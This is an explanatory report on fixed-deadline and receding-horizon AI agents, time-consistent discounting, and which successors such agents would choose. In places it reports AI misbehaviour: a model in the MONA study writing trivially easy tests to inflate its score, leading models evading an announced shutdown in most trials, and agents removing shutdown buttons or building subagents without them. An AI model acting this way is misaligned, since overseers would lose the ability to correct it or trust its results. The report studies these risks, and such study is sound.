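# Fixed-deadline and receding-horizon agents, and the successors each would choose

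## Two kinds of short horizon

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, and its horizon is the period of future time it takes into account when choosing. Someone saving for retirement has a horizon of decades; a day trader who closes every position by evening may have one of hours. AI safety researchers are interested in short horizons because an AI system that doesn't care about the distant future seems to have less reason to scheme for it. But a horizon can be short in two ways. A fixed-deadline agent cares about what happens up to a set date and nothing after it. A receding-horizon agent always cares about a fixed number of steps ahead, so its cutoff moves forward as time passes.

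Even specialists can easily miss the difference. In June 2019 the machine learning researcher David Krueger published *Let's talk about convergent rationality* on the Alignment Forum, a technical AI safety site. In the post, he asks whether AI systems tend to become more rational as they become more intelligent. In the comments, he suggested that an AI with a horizon of a million years and no other restriction might be both flawed and formidable. There may be a sense in which it is irrational, he wrote, because its preferences would be inconsistent over time. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, did not see why it would be irrational. Krueger then tried a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second, and then of zero. Shah answered that an AI with a horizon of zero never does anything and is basically a rock, but that one with a horizon of a hundred-millionth of a second is still rational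 and just has odd preferences. He pointed out that people also have desires with an end date, such as wanting ice cream in the next half hour and not caring much after that.

Krueger then brought up AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, whose finite-horizon versions, as Krueger understood it, have this same problem of inconsistency. Shah then realized that for several comments the two had been using "finite horizon" to describe different agents. Krueger probably meant a system whose goals always reach five seconds ahead, so that two seconds later they reach seven seconds from the start. Shah had meant an agent that cares about the next five seconds, then two seconds later about the remaining three, and eventually about nothing. Shah now agreed that the agent with the moving cut-off has preferences that are inconsistent over time, and thought it seemed both less rational and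 less competent at pursuing goals.

### Windows, later selves and successors

We can state the difference exactly by dividing time into numbered steps. At each step, the world is in some state and the agent takes an action, and together these determine the probability of each possible next state. This framework comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) uses it too. The score at each step is called the reward. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each situation the agent may meet. A planning agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, which is the average total over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

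Everything then depends on which rewards go into the total. In general an agent at time k multiplies the reward of each later time t by some number, its discount weight for t, before adding up. For the two agents here every weight is either 1 or 0, and the steps with weight 1 make up the agent's window. A fixed-deadline agent with deadline m adds up

r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(m),

and a receding-horizon agent with horizon H adds up

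r(k) + r(k+1) + … + r(k+H−1).

The deadline m is a date, while H is a length of time. The last term of the receding-horizon agent's sum depends on the present time k, so that agent's cut-off moves as k increases. An agent "cares about" a reward, in a sense that implies nothing about feelings, if the reward has a weight above zero in its sum.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, call the two kinds "fixed lifetime" and "constant horizon" (their fixed lifetime excludes step m, which the sum above includes). *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) calls them "fixed finite lifetime" and "sliding fixed-size horizon", and adds that the fixed one is time-consistent and the sliding one is not. Time consistency has an exact test. This report counts the present step as the first of the H steps. Krueger and Shah were also confused by this convention.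 Shah's rock has a horizon of zero steps, while Krueger meant a learner that maximises the reward of its current action and ignores the rest, which has H = 1 by this report's count.

With H = 3 and a deadline of 3, the windows look like this:

| Time now | Steps the fixed-deadline agent cares about | Steps the receding-horizon agent cares about |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 2, 3 | 2, 3, 4 |
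| 3 | 3 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | none | 4, 5, 6 |
| 5 | none | 5, 6, 7 |

At time 1 the two agents' windows coincide, so they rank all complete courses of events alike. Their preferences differ from time 2 on. At time 1 neither agent gives any weight to a reward at step 4, but at time 2 the receding-horizon agent gives it full weight while the fixed-deadline agent still gives it none. By time 4 the fixed-deadline agent's window is empty. Every policy then earns it a total of zero, so its goal no longer favours any action over another.

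An agent whose window is empty because its deadline has passed may well keep running. Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define a fixed deadline by the condition that actions after it have no effect on utility (the agent's overall score), and they remark that a deadline belongs mainly to the utility function rather than to the environment. A timer that stops a machine also need not shorten its horizon. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, describes an agent that stops automatically after a set number of steps, but deliberately leaves the stop out of the world model the agent uses for planning, so the agent plans as if it would never stop.

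An agent's later self is the same agent at a later time, considered as a separate chooser with its own window. This distinction is useful whenever the agent's aims can change over time. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt and colleagues study agents whose reward function someone may alter while they run. They draw the same agent at successive times as "agent 1" and "agent 2", each with its own objective, and ask what agent 1 would do to bring agent 2's objective into line with its own. A receding-horizon agent's aims can change even if nobody alters its rewards, because its window slides forward.

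A successor is any agent that acts after the present one because of what the present one did. It could be a new system that the agent builds, or the agent itself after it has rewritten its own code. In a comment on *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"*, dxu treats self-modification and building a successor as the same thing, since the modified agent is the successor. This seems right for the choice of a horizon, because the present agent cares about what the next agent will do, regardless of whether that agent runs on the old hardware.

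### Why anyone would want a short-sighted machine

In AI safety, the usual name for a short horizon is myopia. LessWrong's *Myopia* page defines it as short-sightedness in planning and decision-making. In its extreme form, the agent considers only immediate rewards. The definition does not distinguish a fixed deadline from a moving window, and much of the case for myopia applies to both.

Much of that case concerns power. Money, computing resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable agent may pursue them whatever its goal is. But acquiring power takes time, and using it takes more. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith therefore lists an "adequate time horizon" among the conditions an AI system must meet before it would seek power in the dangerous way. The system must care about consequences far enough ahead to both gain power and benefit from it. An AI with ten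 minutes to finish a coding task might in principle do better with a lot of stolen computing capacity, but not have time to steal it. Carlsmith expects that the worst forms of power-seeking need a fair amount of patience, though a faster system needs less.

Shutdown is a closely related worry, since an agent that is off collects no further reward. In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley proves that, under conditions that look innocuous, agents patient enough to be useful will sometimes give up reward early on to prevent (or cause) their shutdown button being pressed later. Thornley uses "patience" to mean willingness to give up some reward now for more later, and the more patient the agent, the more it will give up to control the button.

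Holtman gives three reasons for building a receding-horizon agent, which acts indefinitely but always plans only N steps ahead. It will never start a plan whose rewards all come more than N steps later, so its overseers have less to foresee. Mistakes in its reward function about the far future do no immediate harm. And if the agent ever fought humans, they could exploit its short planning horizon.

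Experiments also support a method that shortens the horizon in training. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) study reward hacking, where a system earns a high score in a way its designers would not want, and focus on hacks that take more than one step. In one experiment, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote the code. Ordinary reinforcement learning lets the later score for the code influence how the model learns to write tests, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. Its measured score rose, while the quality of its code on good hidden tests stayed low. MONA trains each action only on the reward for that action, and replaces the later rewards with an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be. The model then had nothing to gain from easy tests, and its code did much better on the hidden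 ones. Farquhar and colleagues describe the agent at any given time as indifferent to the results of that same agent at a future time. They caution that the method removes one incentive but does not guarantee that a trained system will never carry out a hack in several steps.

Models may also resist shutdown for the sake of near payoffs. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and announced partway through that the next request for a problem would shut the model down. The three most capable models found a way to carry on between 88% and 95% of the time. Thorstad finds this unsurprising, as the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown served any purpose. He notes that clearer instructions eliminated the resistance in a follow-up test on three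 leading models. The payoff in the experiment was finishing a list of problems, which would fall inside all but the very shortest window. A short horizon therefore removes the motive to resist shutdown for the sake of next year, but not any motive to resist it for the sake of the next few minutes.

### What a short horizon costs

The most obvious drawback of a short horizon is that it makes a system worse at long tasks. Carlsmith thinks many jobs people want from AI take little time, and he sees no strong commercial case for systems with unlimited horizons. But he gives "help this company grow over the next five years" and managing a retirement portfolio as examples of jobs that need a longer view. A system that gives no weight to year five will not do these jobs well unless its rewards incorporate someone else's foresight.

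MONA does build it in, through the overseer's approval, but a system that learns only the plans its overseer can appreciate will miss brilliant plans that the overseer cannot. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of Move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol, a move that top players at first took for a blunder. They judged that the dangers in early 2025 did not yet justify this loss, and advised against training the systems of that time with their method. Thorstad complains more generally that research on shutdown has led to remedies with a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of performance, and wants better evidence of the danger before anyone accepts that loss.

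The agent also loses concern for whatever it leaves behind. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a 2021 post on the same problem, describes a toy environment with a single button. An agent that presses it gains 1 point in the current episode (one complete run of the task) and loses 10 in the next. An agent that cares only about the current episode presses the button. This is a good sign for safety, because an agent that holds back for the sake of the next episode might also behave well during training for the sake of what it could do afterwards. But pressing the button is bad for anyone who has to live through the next episode. The ten lost points could stand for a depleted battery or a polluted river, and the agent has no reason to prevent damage that falls outside its horizon.

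### Who acts next

A system designed with a short horizon may still influence what succeeds it. This is an old concern about safety properties in general. When Nate Soares and colleagues framed the shutdown problem in 2015, they wanted an agent that would let its programmers switch it off and, as Thorstad recounts, would also preserve their ability to correct or shut down the system as it evolves. Thorstad leaves the second requirement aside, as much of the debate does, but it is hard to ignore when the safety property is a short horizon. If a short-sighted agent had reason to build a far-sighted one, its short sight would protect people only until it got the opportunity. In the thread where Krueger and Shah had talked past each other, Donald Hobson raised the general issue that an agent will get rid of some kinds of irrationality, by modifying itself or building a subagent, but not others.

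Suppose a fixed-deadline agent and a receding-horizon agent could each choose a successor and set its horizon. The successor might stop caring at its maker's cut-off, or it might have a moving window, a longer one, or no cut-off at all. Which horizon would each agent choose?

Saying that an agent "would choose" a successor can mean that it wants that successor or merely that it does not mind it. Thornley gives the standard definitions. An agent strictly prefers X to Y if it ranks X at least as high as Y and does not rank Y at least as high as X. It is indifferent if it ranks each at least as high as the other. Thornley also allows for an agent that ranks neither at least as high as the other, but this cannot happen with agents that compare totals, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. To compare successors A and B, the agent adds up the reward it expects within its present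 window if A takes over, then does the same for B. If A's total is higher, the agent wants A rather than B and will give up anything less than the difference to get it. If the totals are equal, it does not mind which takes over and will give up nothing to influence the choice.

Indifference is fragile because, as Thornley notes, any improvement to one of two options between which an agent is indifferent, however small, produces a strict preference. Carey shows in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) how this can undermine a safety measure. Suppose that designers give an AI system, on shutdown, exactly the reward it would have expected had it kept running, so that it is indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. If getting around the button would leave the system slightly worse off, it will let people shut it down. But it could just as easily find a use for the button's parts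 or computing power, and then a slight benefit is enough for it to remove the button or build subagents without one. Even if designers could keep the system exactly indifferent at all times, its goals would often not determine which action it takes.

An agent that wants a short-sighted successor will work to get one and will resist being given a far-sighted one. If it merely does not mind having a short-sighted successor, the successor's horizon will depend on unrelated factors, such as which design is cheaper to build or ready first.

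## When an agent's later selves disagree with it

Every agent that keeps running has at least one successor, itself one step later. If that later self will want what the present self wants, the present self doesn't need to arrange anything. Whether they will agree depends on how the agent weighs the future, and an economist worked out the main condition for agreement decades before anyone applied it to machines.

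### Distance and date

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, pictures a person who has a fixed stock of goods to consume over some period and draws up the best plan today. If nothing unexpected happens and the person is free to reconsider next month, whether they stick to the plan depends on why they give a future pleasure the weight they do. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne next September 26, which may have a certain weight because the date is so many months away or because it is his birthday. If distance matters, the weight will change as the day approaches, and probably rise, but it stays the same if only the calendar date matters.

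Strotz's person, standing at time τ, adds up over all dates t the quantity

λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t).

Here u is the satisfaction from consuming C(t) at date t, and it may also depend on the date itself. The discount function λ depends only on the distance between t and the present. As time passes, u stays tied to calendar dates while λ shifts forward with the present.

Strotz proves that the original plan is sure to remain the best one as the planning date τ moves forward only if the discount function λ is exponential, meaning λ(t − τ) = k^(t − τ) for some constant k. Someone deciding in 1956 how to divide consumption between 1957 and 1958 must weigh those two years against each other. In 1957 the same person faces the same division, but the years are now zero and one year away instead of one and two. The two decisions agree if the ratio between one year's weight and the next is the same at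 every distance, and only exponential discounting has that property. More generally, the later weights have to be a positive multiple of the earlier ones, because multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which plan is best.

Both short-sighted agents fit this scheme. Strotz describes a moving horizon in a footnote, where λ is zero beyond some distance H, so the cut-off at time τ is H + τ. The receding-horizon agent is the case where λ is 1 up to the cut-off and 0 after it. This λ is not exponential, so the agent will sometimes abandon its plans. The fixed-deadline agent's cut-off belongs in u instead, because the agent places no value on anything after the deadline, whatever the present date. The agent's λ is 1 everywhere, which is exponential with k = 1, so it keeps to its plans.

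### Weights that change with age

Strotz's λ has the same shape throughout a person's life. *Time Consistent Discounting* drops this restriction and lets the agent use a new list of weights at every step. The weight that the agent at time k gives to the reward at time t is d(k, t). For the fixed-deadline agent, d(k, t) is 1 as long as t ≤ m, and for the receding-horizon agent, it is 1 as long as t − k < H. Such lists can also describe a person who plans a few months ahead as a child and thinks about retirement as an adult. Lattimore and Hutter (2013) give this example in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, the later version of the same work.

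An agent is time-consistent, on their definition, if the best policies by the weights of one time are also the best policies by the weights of any other time, in every possible environment. Their Theorem 13 states that this holds exactly when, for each time k, there is a positive number α(k) such that

d(k, t) = α(k) · d(1, t) for every t from k onwards.

A short proof shows that this condition is sufficient. At time k the rewards before k are settled, so the remaining policies differ only in the rewards R(t) that they lead the agent to expect from k onwards. The agent at time k values a policy at the sum of d(k, t)·R(t) over those times. By the condition, d(k, t) equals α(k)·d(1, t), so this sum is α(k) times the value that the agent at time 1 would give to the same future. Because α(k) is positive, the same policy has the largest value for both selves. This holds for every k, so all the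 agent's selves choose alike.

To prove that the condition is also necessary, Lattimore and Hutter construct a choice on which any two selves who violate it disagree. The agent can have a reward of r earlier or a reward of 1 later. Each self takes the earlier reward if r is larger than the ratio of its later weight to its earlier weight. If two selves have different ratios and r is set halfway between them, one self takes the earlier reward and the other waits. They treat weights of zero separately. If one self gives a reward no weight and the other gives it some, the first counts both options as best while the second counts only one, which is also inconsistent by their definition.

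The fixed-deadline agent passes this test. With a deadline of 3, its weights at time 1 are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on. At time 2, its weights from step 2 onwards are 1, 1, 0, 0, the same numbers as before, so α(2) = 1. The receding-horizon agent with H = 3 also starts with 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, but at time 2 its weights from step 2 onwards are 1, 1, 1, 0. Its weight on step 4 has changed from 0 to 1, so it fails the test, because no α(2) satisfies 1 = α(2) · 0.

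Any other list of weights tied to dates also gives a consistent agent. Lattimore and Hutter mention weights of 1/t^β with β above 1, which give an agent that looks further ahead as it gets older but never revises a plan. If the weights depend only on distance, though, the theorem implies Strotz's result that they must be exponential. The weight of step t + 1 at time 2 must equal the weight of step t at time 1, because both steps are the same distance ahead. By the theorem, it must also equal α(2) times the weight of step t + 1 at time 1. So each weight is the same multiple of the next.

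A counterpart of this result holds in continuous time. Drouhin (2017), in *Non-Stationary Additive Utility and Time Consistency*, proves it for an agent whose satisfaction from consumption, and not only the weight on that satisfaction, may depend on both the date of the decision and the date of the consumption. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the date of the decision enters as a separate factor multiplying everything else.

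### Three properties that are easy to confuse

Drouhin complains that economists came to confuse consistency with stationarity, a different property, because both lead to exponential discounting. Halevy (2015) distinguishes the two in *Time Consistency* and adds a third property.

- Preferences are stationary if, asked at a single time, the agent ranks the two payments the same way when both move back by the same delay.
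- They are time-invariant if the ranking stays the same when both payments and the moment of asking all move by the same amount.
- They are time-consistent if the ranking stays the same when only the moment of asking moves and the payments keep their dates.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Suppose an agent is time-invariant and time-consistent, and today it prefers $110 in a week to $100 now. By invariance, in four weeks it will prefer $110 a week later to $100 right away. By consistency, it has the same preference between those two payments today. So today's ranking doesn't change when both payments are delayed by four weeks, which is stationarity. The other two cases work the same way. *Monotone additive statistics* (2021) extends this reasoning to rewards that arrive at a random time, again deriving stationarity from consistency and invariance.

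An exponential discounter with a constant rate has all three properties. The two short-sighted agents have one each, and a small example shows that neither is stationary. Let H = 3 and the deadline be 3. At time 1, each agent chooses between a reward of 2 at step 2 and a reward of 3 at step 3. Both steps are inside both windows, so both agents choose the 3. If the agents still choose at time 1 but both rewards come one step later, the choice is between 2 at step 3 and 3 at step 4. Step 4 is outside both windows, so both agents choose the 2.

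So far the two agents have given the same answers. Suppose we ask them again at time 2 to choose between 2 at step 3 and 3 at step 4. The fixed-deadline agent still chooses the 2, keeping its answer about those dates. The receding-horizon agent now chooses the 3, which reverses its answer about those dates but repeats the answer it gave at time 1 to a choice between one step away and two steps away. The fixed-deadline agent is thus consistent but not time-invariant, and the receding-horizon agent is the reverse. Telling them apart requires comparing answers given at different times.

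Violating stationarity is not in itself a fault. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who wants wine on day 10 in particular. This preference violates stationarity, but the person and their future self agree about day 10. Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in consistency and none in stationarity.

Halevy also tested how often the properties go together in people. In week 0, first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia chose between $100 immediately and various amounts from $99 to $110 a week later. They then made the same choices with the $100 coming in week 4 and the other amounts in week 5. In week 4, they chose again between that week and the next. Each of the three sets of choices showed the amount at which a student switched to waiting. Equal switching amounts in the two sets from week 0 indicate stationarity, in the two sets offering $100 immediately,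 made four weeks apart, indicate time invariance, and in the two sets about weeks 4 and 5 indicate consistency.

The table pairs each pattern with an idealised agent that would produce it. The last columns give the number of students with each pattern, first in the main experiment and then in a second one with a five-week gap.

| Properties | An agent with this pattern | Main (117 students) | Second (59 students) |
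|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Exponential discounter | 41 | 22 |
| Time-invariant only | Receding-horizon agent | 12 | 6 |
| Time-consistent only | Fixed-deadline agent | 15 | 3 |
| Stationary only | Exponential discounter whose rate changes with age | 25 | 12 |
| None | Agent that cares only about the current episode | 24 | 16 |

In the main experiment, 56 of the 117 students (48%) were consistent. Ignoring differences of a dollar raises the figure to 60%. A researcher who asked only in week 0 would have misjudged 40 of the 117: 25 looked stationary but later changed their minds, and 15 looked as if they would change their minds but didn't. Economists who infer inconsistency from a single sitting assume time invariance, which many of these students did not have.

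In the main experiment, a coin toss decided whether the week-0 or the week-4 choice would count, so a cautious student could have hedged by answering both the same way. Halevy removed this incentive in the second experiment by paying only for the later choices, which students did not know about in advance. The share of consistent students was still 42%. The choices were about money, however, and only four students in each class were paid from the $100 lists. Some students may also have changed their minds because they were short of cash. Halevy suggests this could explain why, of the 25 students in the main experiment who took every immediate payment on one of the $100 lists, only four were time-invariant.

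The students with the fixed-deadline pattern may not have had anything like a deadline in their preferences either. Halevy points out that a student who expects to miss more classes towards the end of term has a calendar-based reason to distrust late payments, and will choose consistently if that expectation proves right. The experiment shows that the patterns are distinct and that each occurs in some people, but it does not show that any of these people had a sharp cutoff in time beyond which they stopped caring about outcomes.

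### When disagreement gives a motive to bind

A receding-horizon agent fails the test of consistency, and so does Strotz's person. On noticing the problem, that person may restrain their later selves or settle for a plan they will actually follow. But the test is too broad for failure alone to show that an agent has a reason to do either.

Take an agent at time k and its later self at time j, which can influence only the rewards from j onwards. The earlier self can gain by binding the later one only if it gives some weight to those rewards, since otherwise it is indifferent to what the later self does. The two selves' weights on those rewards must also differ by more than a common factor, since otherwise the later self will do what the earlier one would have done in its place, as in the easy half of Theorem 13. When both conditions hold, and the later self also gives some weight to those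 rewards, there is always some possible choice in which the later self gains by its own weights and the earlier self loses by its own.

The fixed-deadline agent never meets the second condition, since all its selves use the same weights. An agent with H = 1, which cares only about the reward of its current step, never meets the first, because the only reward the earlier self cared about is in the past by the time the next self acts. This agent still fails the formal test. At time 1 it regards all possible actions at time 2 as equally good, but at time 2 it regards only the most rewarding action as good, so the sets of best policies differ. The two selves don't disagree, however, because the earlier one is indifferent to what the later one does.

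The same is true of an agent whose window is the current episode. Within an episode it is a fixed-deadline agent, and its selves agree. It fails the formal test at the boundary between episodes, where rewards that had no weight suddenly have full weight. But no self in the first episode gives any weight to the second, so none of them objects to what the later selves will do. In the button environment from *Open Problems with Myopia*, the agent in the second episode would have preferred its predecessor to leave the button alone, but it can't change what its predecessor did. An agent can bind only its later selves, so a disagreement matters only if an earlier self objects to a later one.

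With H of 2 or more, a receding-horizon agent meets both conditions. The windows at times k and k + 1 share H − 1 steps, so the earlier self cares about something the later one controls. The later self also gives full weight to step k + H, to which the earlier self gives none. In the example with H = 3, the agent at time 1 wants the reward of 2 at step 3 but can predict that at time 2 it will choose the reward of 3 at step 4. By its present weights it would lose 2, so it would give up any amount less than 2 from its reward at step 1 to prevent the switch, if it could. Each self has this kind of conflict with the next H − 1 selves and is indifferent to all later ones.

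The selves' different weights do harm only if a later self has the chance to trade a reward inside the old window for one beyond it. Lattimore and Hutter note that game-playing programs commonly search a fixed number of moves ahead, which gives them a receding horizon, but that this seldom causes them serious problems. They presume that most strategic games don't offer such trades.

Some AI safety literature defines short-sightedness in a way that hides these differences. In *IID vs Myopia*, a LessWrong post, Abram Demski suggests calling an agent's goal myopic if it is not dynamically consistent, meaning that the weight it gives a reward depends on more than the reward's date. By that definition, agents that care only about the current step or the current episode are myopic, as are agents with a receding horizon of any length. A fixed-deadline agent is not myopic, even if its deadline is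 a minute away. The definition describes a real feature of how the goal is built, but it covers both agents that have a motive to bind their later selves and agents that have none.

Demski also raises the possibility that the indifferent selves of a one-step agent could bargain with one another, like players who cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Each might then give up a little to benefit the others, and together they would start to act like a single far-sighted agent. To keep the agent short-sighted, its designers need a decision procedure that rules out such cooperation. This danger is separate from the motive to bind, because it arises from agreement between selves who want different things and doesn't require any of them to care about the others' rewards.

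### How much the disagreement can cost

An agent's motive to bind its later selves can be strong or negligible, depending on how much the earlier self stands to lose. Lattimore and Hutter measure this loss as regret, which is the value of the plan the agent would like all its later selves to follow, minus the value of what happens if each self does whatever looks best by its own weights at the time. Both values use the agent's weights at time 1.

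Their Theorem 15 puts a ceiling on this loss. For each pair of successive selves, take the difference between their weights at every remaining step, ignore the sign, and add these differences up. Call the result Δ(k, k + 1). If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the regret is at most

Δ(1, 2) + Δ(2, 3) + … + Δ(T − 1, T),

where T is the first time at which the original self has nothing left to gain or lose. (If T would be infinite, the theorem allows a cut-off at the point where what remains is small, and adds that small amount to the ceiling.) Selves whose weights are nearly the same can therefore do each other little harm. Rounding errors in a consistent agent's weights, for instance, will not ruin its plans.

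For the receding-horizon agent, the ceiling is useless. Its successive windows differ only at the step that has just come into view, and the difference there is 1. The original self gives weight only to the first H steps, so T is H + 1 and the sum is H. The 2011 version of the theorem has an extra term, which compares the original self's weights with those at time T. These two windows do not overlap, so the term adds another H and makes the ceiling 2H. But H rewards of at most 1 each can never total more than H, so neither ceiling rules out any possible loss. The loss can be severe. Lattimore and Hutter give an example of an agent with H = 2 that puts off collecting a reward forever.

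The result is very different if the agent discounts exponentially inside its window. Such agents arise naturally when a designer wants ordinary exponential discounting but the computer can only look N steps ahead, and Lattimore and Hutter work through this case. Let γ, a number between 0 and 1, be the factor by which a reward's weight shrinks with each step of delay. Since a common factor makes no difference to any self's choices, we can write the weight of step t as γ^(t − 1) for every self whose window includes it. Successive selves again differ only at the step that has just come into view, but now the difference is small. For the first two selves it is γ^N, for the next two γ^(N + 1), and so on. Adding up N such terms gives

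γ^N + γ^(N + 1) + … + γ^(2N − 1).

The original self can gain at most 1 + γ + … + γ^(N − 1) over its window of N steps. The most it can lose because of its later selves is γ^N times that amount. With γ = 0.9, this is about 0.5% of the maximum gain for a window of 50 steps and about 35% for a window of 10.

The size of the conflict therefore depends on how much weight the agent gives to rewards at the edge of its window. If that weight is close to zero, a step that comes into view hardly changes what the agent wants, so the agent would give up almost no reward to bind its later selves. The conflict isn't limited in this way for an agent that gives full weight to every step up to its horizon and none to steps beyond it, however long its window is.

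## What an agent does when it cannot bind its later selves

The receding-horizon agent with H = 3 from the earlier example wants a reward of 2 at step 3, but when it chooses at step 2, it will go for a reward of 3 at step 4. Suppose it can also take a reward of 1.5 at step 1 and end the game. Its reward then depends on whether it foresees its change of mind and, if so, whether it can do anything about it.

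Strotz considers three kinds of planner. A planner who does not foresee the change passes up the 1.5 to wait for the 2, switches to the 3 at step 2, and gets nothing inside its original window. Strotz calls such people spendthrifts. A planner who foresees the change may precommit by removing or penalizing the later option, and then gets the 2. A planner who foresees it but cannot precommit can use what Strotz calls consistent planning, which means choosing "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". This planner takes the 1.5, because it would not follow through on a plan to wait for the 2.

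Economists now call a planner sophisticated if it foresees the conflict and naive if it doesn't. Tyson (2007), in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner*, credits these terms to the economist Robert Pollak. Strotz thought that in a world without uncertainty, anyone who saw the conflict would rather precommit than plan consistently. He thought people don't precommit more often because they don't know what they will want or what will be on offer, so they will give something up to keep their options open. He supposed that most people instead learn to plan consistently as children, from their parents and from social pressure, and occasionally lapse into splurges and binges.

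To the sophisticated planner in the example, binding is worth 0.5, the difference between the 2 it could secure and the 1.5 it will otherwise take. Binding is worth nothing to the naive planner, because it already expects the 2. In *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2005) infer what an agent expects of itself from whether it values binding. An agent that would rather have the 2 as its only later option than have both the 2 and the 3 must expect to choose the 3. An observer can learn this from a single choice at step 1, without asking the agent.

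### Later selves as players

Strotz also tried to work out what a consistent planner does in general, and concluded that it acts like an exponential discounter whose rate matches the slope of its true discount function at the present moment. This gives a strange result for a receding-horizon agent, whose discount function is flat up to the cut-off. The slope at the present moment is zero, so the matching exponential discounter does not discount at all. An agent with a one-hour window would then plan as if it cared equally about every hour until the end of its planning period.

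Strotz's derivation is flawed because it takes as given how much each self leaves for later, which is what the selves disagree about. Each self chooses only how to spread a fixed amount of consumption over the coming instant. Pollak criticised the solution in 1968 and proposed a step-by-step construction in its place. According to the economist Encarnacion, Strotz apparently accepted the criticism.

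Economists later treated consistent planning as a game, because each self's best choice depends on what later selves will do, and their best choices depend on what they inherit. According to Gul and Pesendorfer, Peleg and Yaari in 1973 treated each decision period as a separate player and looked for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. Phelps and Pollak had already found an equilibrium of this kind in a model where the players are successive generations, each deciding how much to save.

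The usual solution today is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. In *Time Consistent Discounting*, Lattimore and Hutter say a policy meets this standard if, after every possible history, the self whose turn it is cannot do better, judged by its own weights, by changing its action while all the other selves keep to the policy. Because the condition also covers histories that never occur when everyone follows the policy, it rules out empty threats, which a self would do better not to carry out.

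If the game has a last decision, a planner can find such a policy by working backwards. In the opening example, the last decision is at step 2, where the agent will choose the 3. The self at step 1 knows this, so it expects nothing from waiting and takes the 1.5. If the reward at step 4 were 1 instead of 3, the self at step 2 would choose the 2, and the self at step 1 could safely wait for it. The first self gives the reward at step 4 no weight, but raising that reward from 1 to 3 makes it take the 1.5 instead of waiting, because the later self will choose differently.

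An agent that maximised a total using one fixed list of weights would never behave like this. Improving one option might make it choose that option, but could not make it switch between two others. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar example to prove that equilibrium among selves is not equivalent to ordinary maximisation, because in general no single list of discount weights reproduces a sophisticated planner's choices.

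An agent that runs indefinitely has no last decision from which to work backwards, but Lattimore and Hutter show that an equilibrium still exists. They cut the game off after a certain number of steps, solve it backwards, and then move the cut-off further and further away. Some subsequence of the resulting solutions always converges to a single policy, which is an equilibrium of the endless game. Their proof assumes that the agent has finitely many possible actions at each step. Gul and Pesendorfer, building on an example by Peleg and Yaari, show that consistent planning may not be well defined when there are infinitely many choices, such as any amount of consumption between 0 and 1.

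### The agent that waits for ever

Lattimore and Hutter's example of an agent that never collects its reward shows how much foresight can matter. At each step t, the agent can either wait or take a reward of t/(t + 1), which is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, and so on. It can take a reward only once and gets nothing afterward. The agent has H = 2, so it cares only about the present step and the next one.

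At step 1 the naive agent compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. It planned to take the 2/3 at step 2, but by then its horizon includes the 3/4 at step 3, so it waits again. By step 10 waiting offers only 1/132 more, 11/12 instead of 10/11, but the agent still waits. It does the same at every later step, so it never gets any reward.

Time-consistent agents avoid this. An exponential discounter whose weights shrink by 10% per step takes the 3/4 at step 3, because the next improvement is no longer worth the delay. A fixed-deadline agent waits until its deadline m and then takes m/(m + 1). Lattimore and Hutter prove that when the weights are consistent, following the original plan, replanning at every step and playing the equilibrium all have the same value, so it makes no difference whether these agents are naive or sophisticated.

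A sophisticated agent with H = 2 chooses by predicting what its next self will do. If the next self will take the reward, the present self should wait, since the next reward is larger and still falls inside the window. If the next self will wait, waiting brings the present self nothing within the window, so it should take the reward now. Each self therefore does the opposite of the next, which allows just two equilibria. In the odd equilibrium, selves at odd steps take the reward if it is still there and selves at even steps wait, so the first self takes 1/2. In the even equilibrium these roles are reversed, so the first self waits and the second takes 2/3.

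The first self can get at most 2/3, by making sure the second self takes the reward. In the odd equilibrium, binding the second self is therefore worth 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. In the even equilibrium, binding is worth nothing because the second self will do what the first wants anyway. The naive agent wrongly thinks binding is worth nothing.

| Agent | What the first self expects | What it gets | What it would pay to bind | What it would gain by binding |
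|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Sophisticated, odd equilibrium | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Sophisticated, even equilibrium | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Disagreement between an agent's selves thus doesn't determine how much the agent would give up to bind them. The naive agent has the most to gain from binding but would give up nothing, while the sophisticated agent would give up at most 1/6, and only if it expects the worse equilibrium.

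If the offer lapsed after some last step N, the agent could work backwards to find which equilibrium to expect. The self at step N would take the reward, the one before it would wait, the one before that would take it, and so on. The first self would therefore take its 1/2 if N is odd and wait if N is even, however large N is. If the offer never lapses, the set-up does not determine which of the two equilibria to expect.

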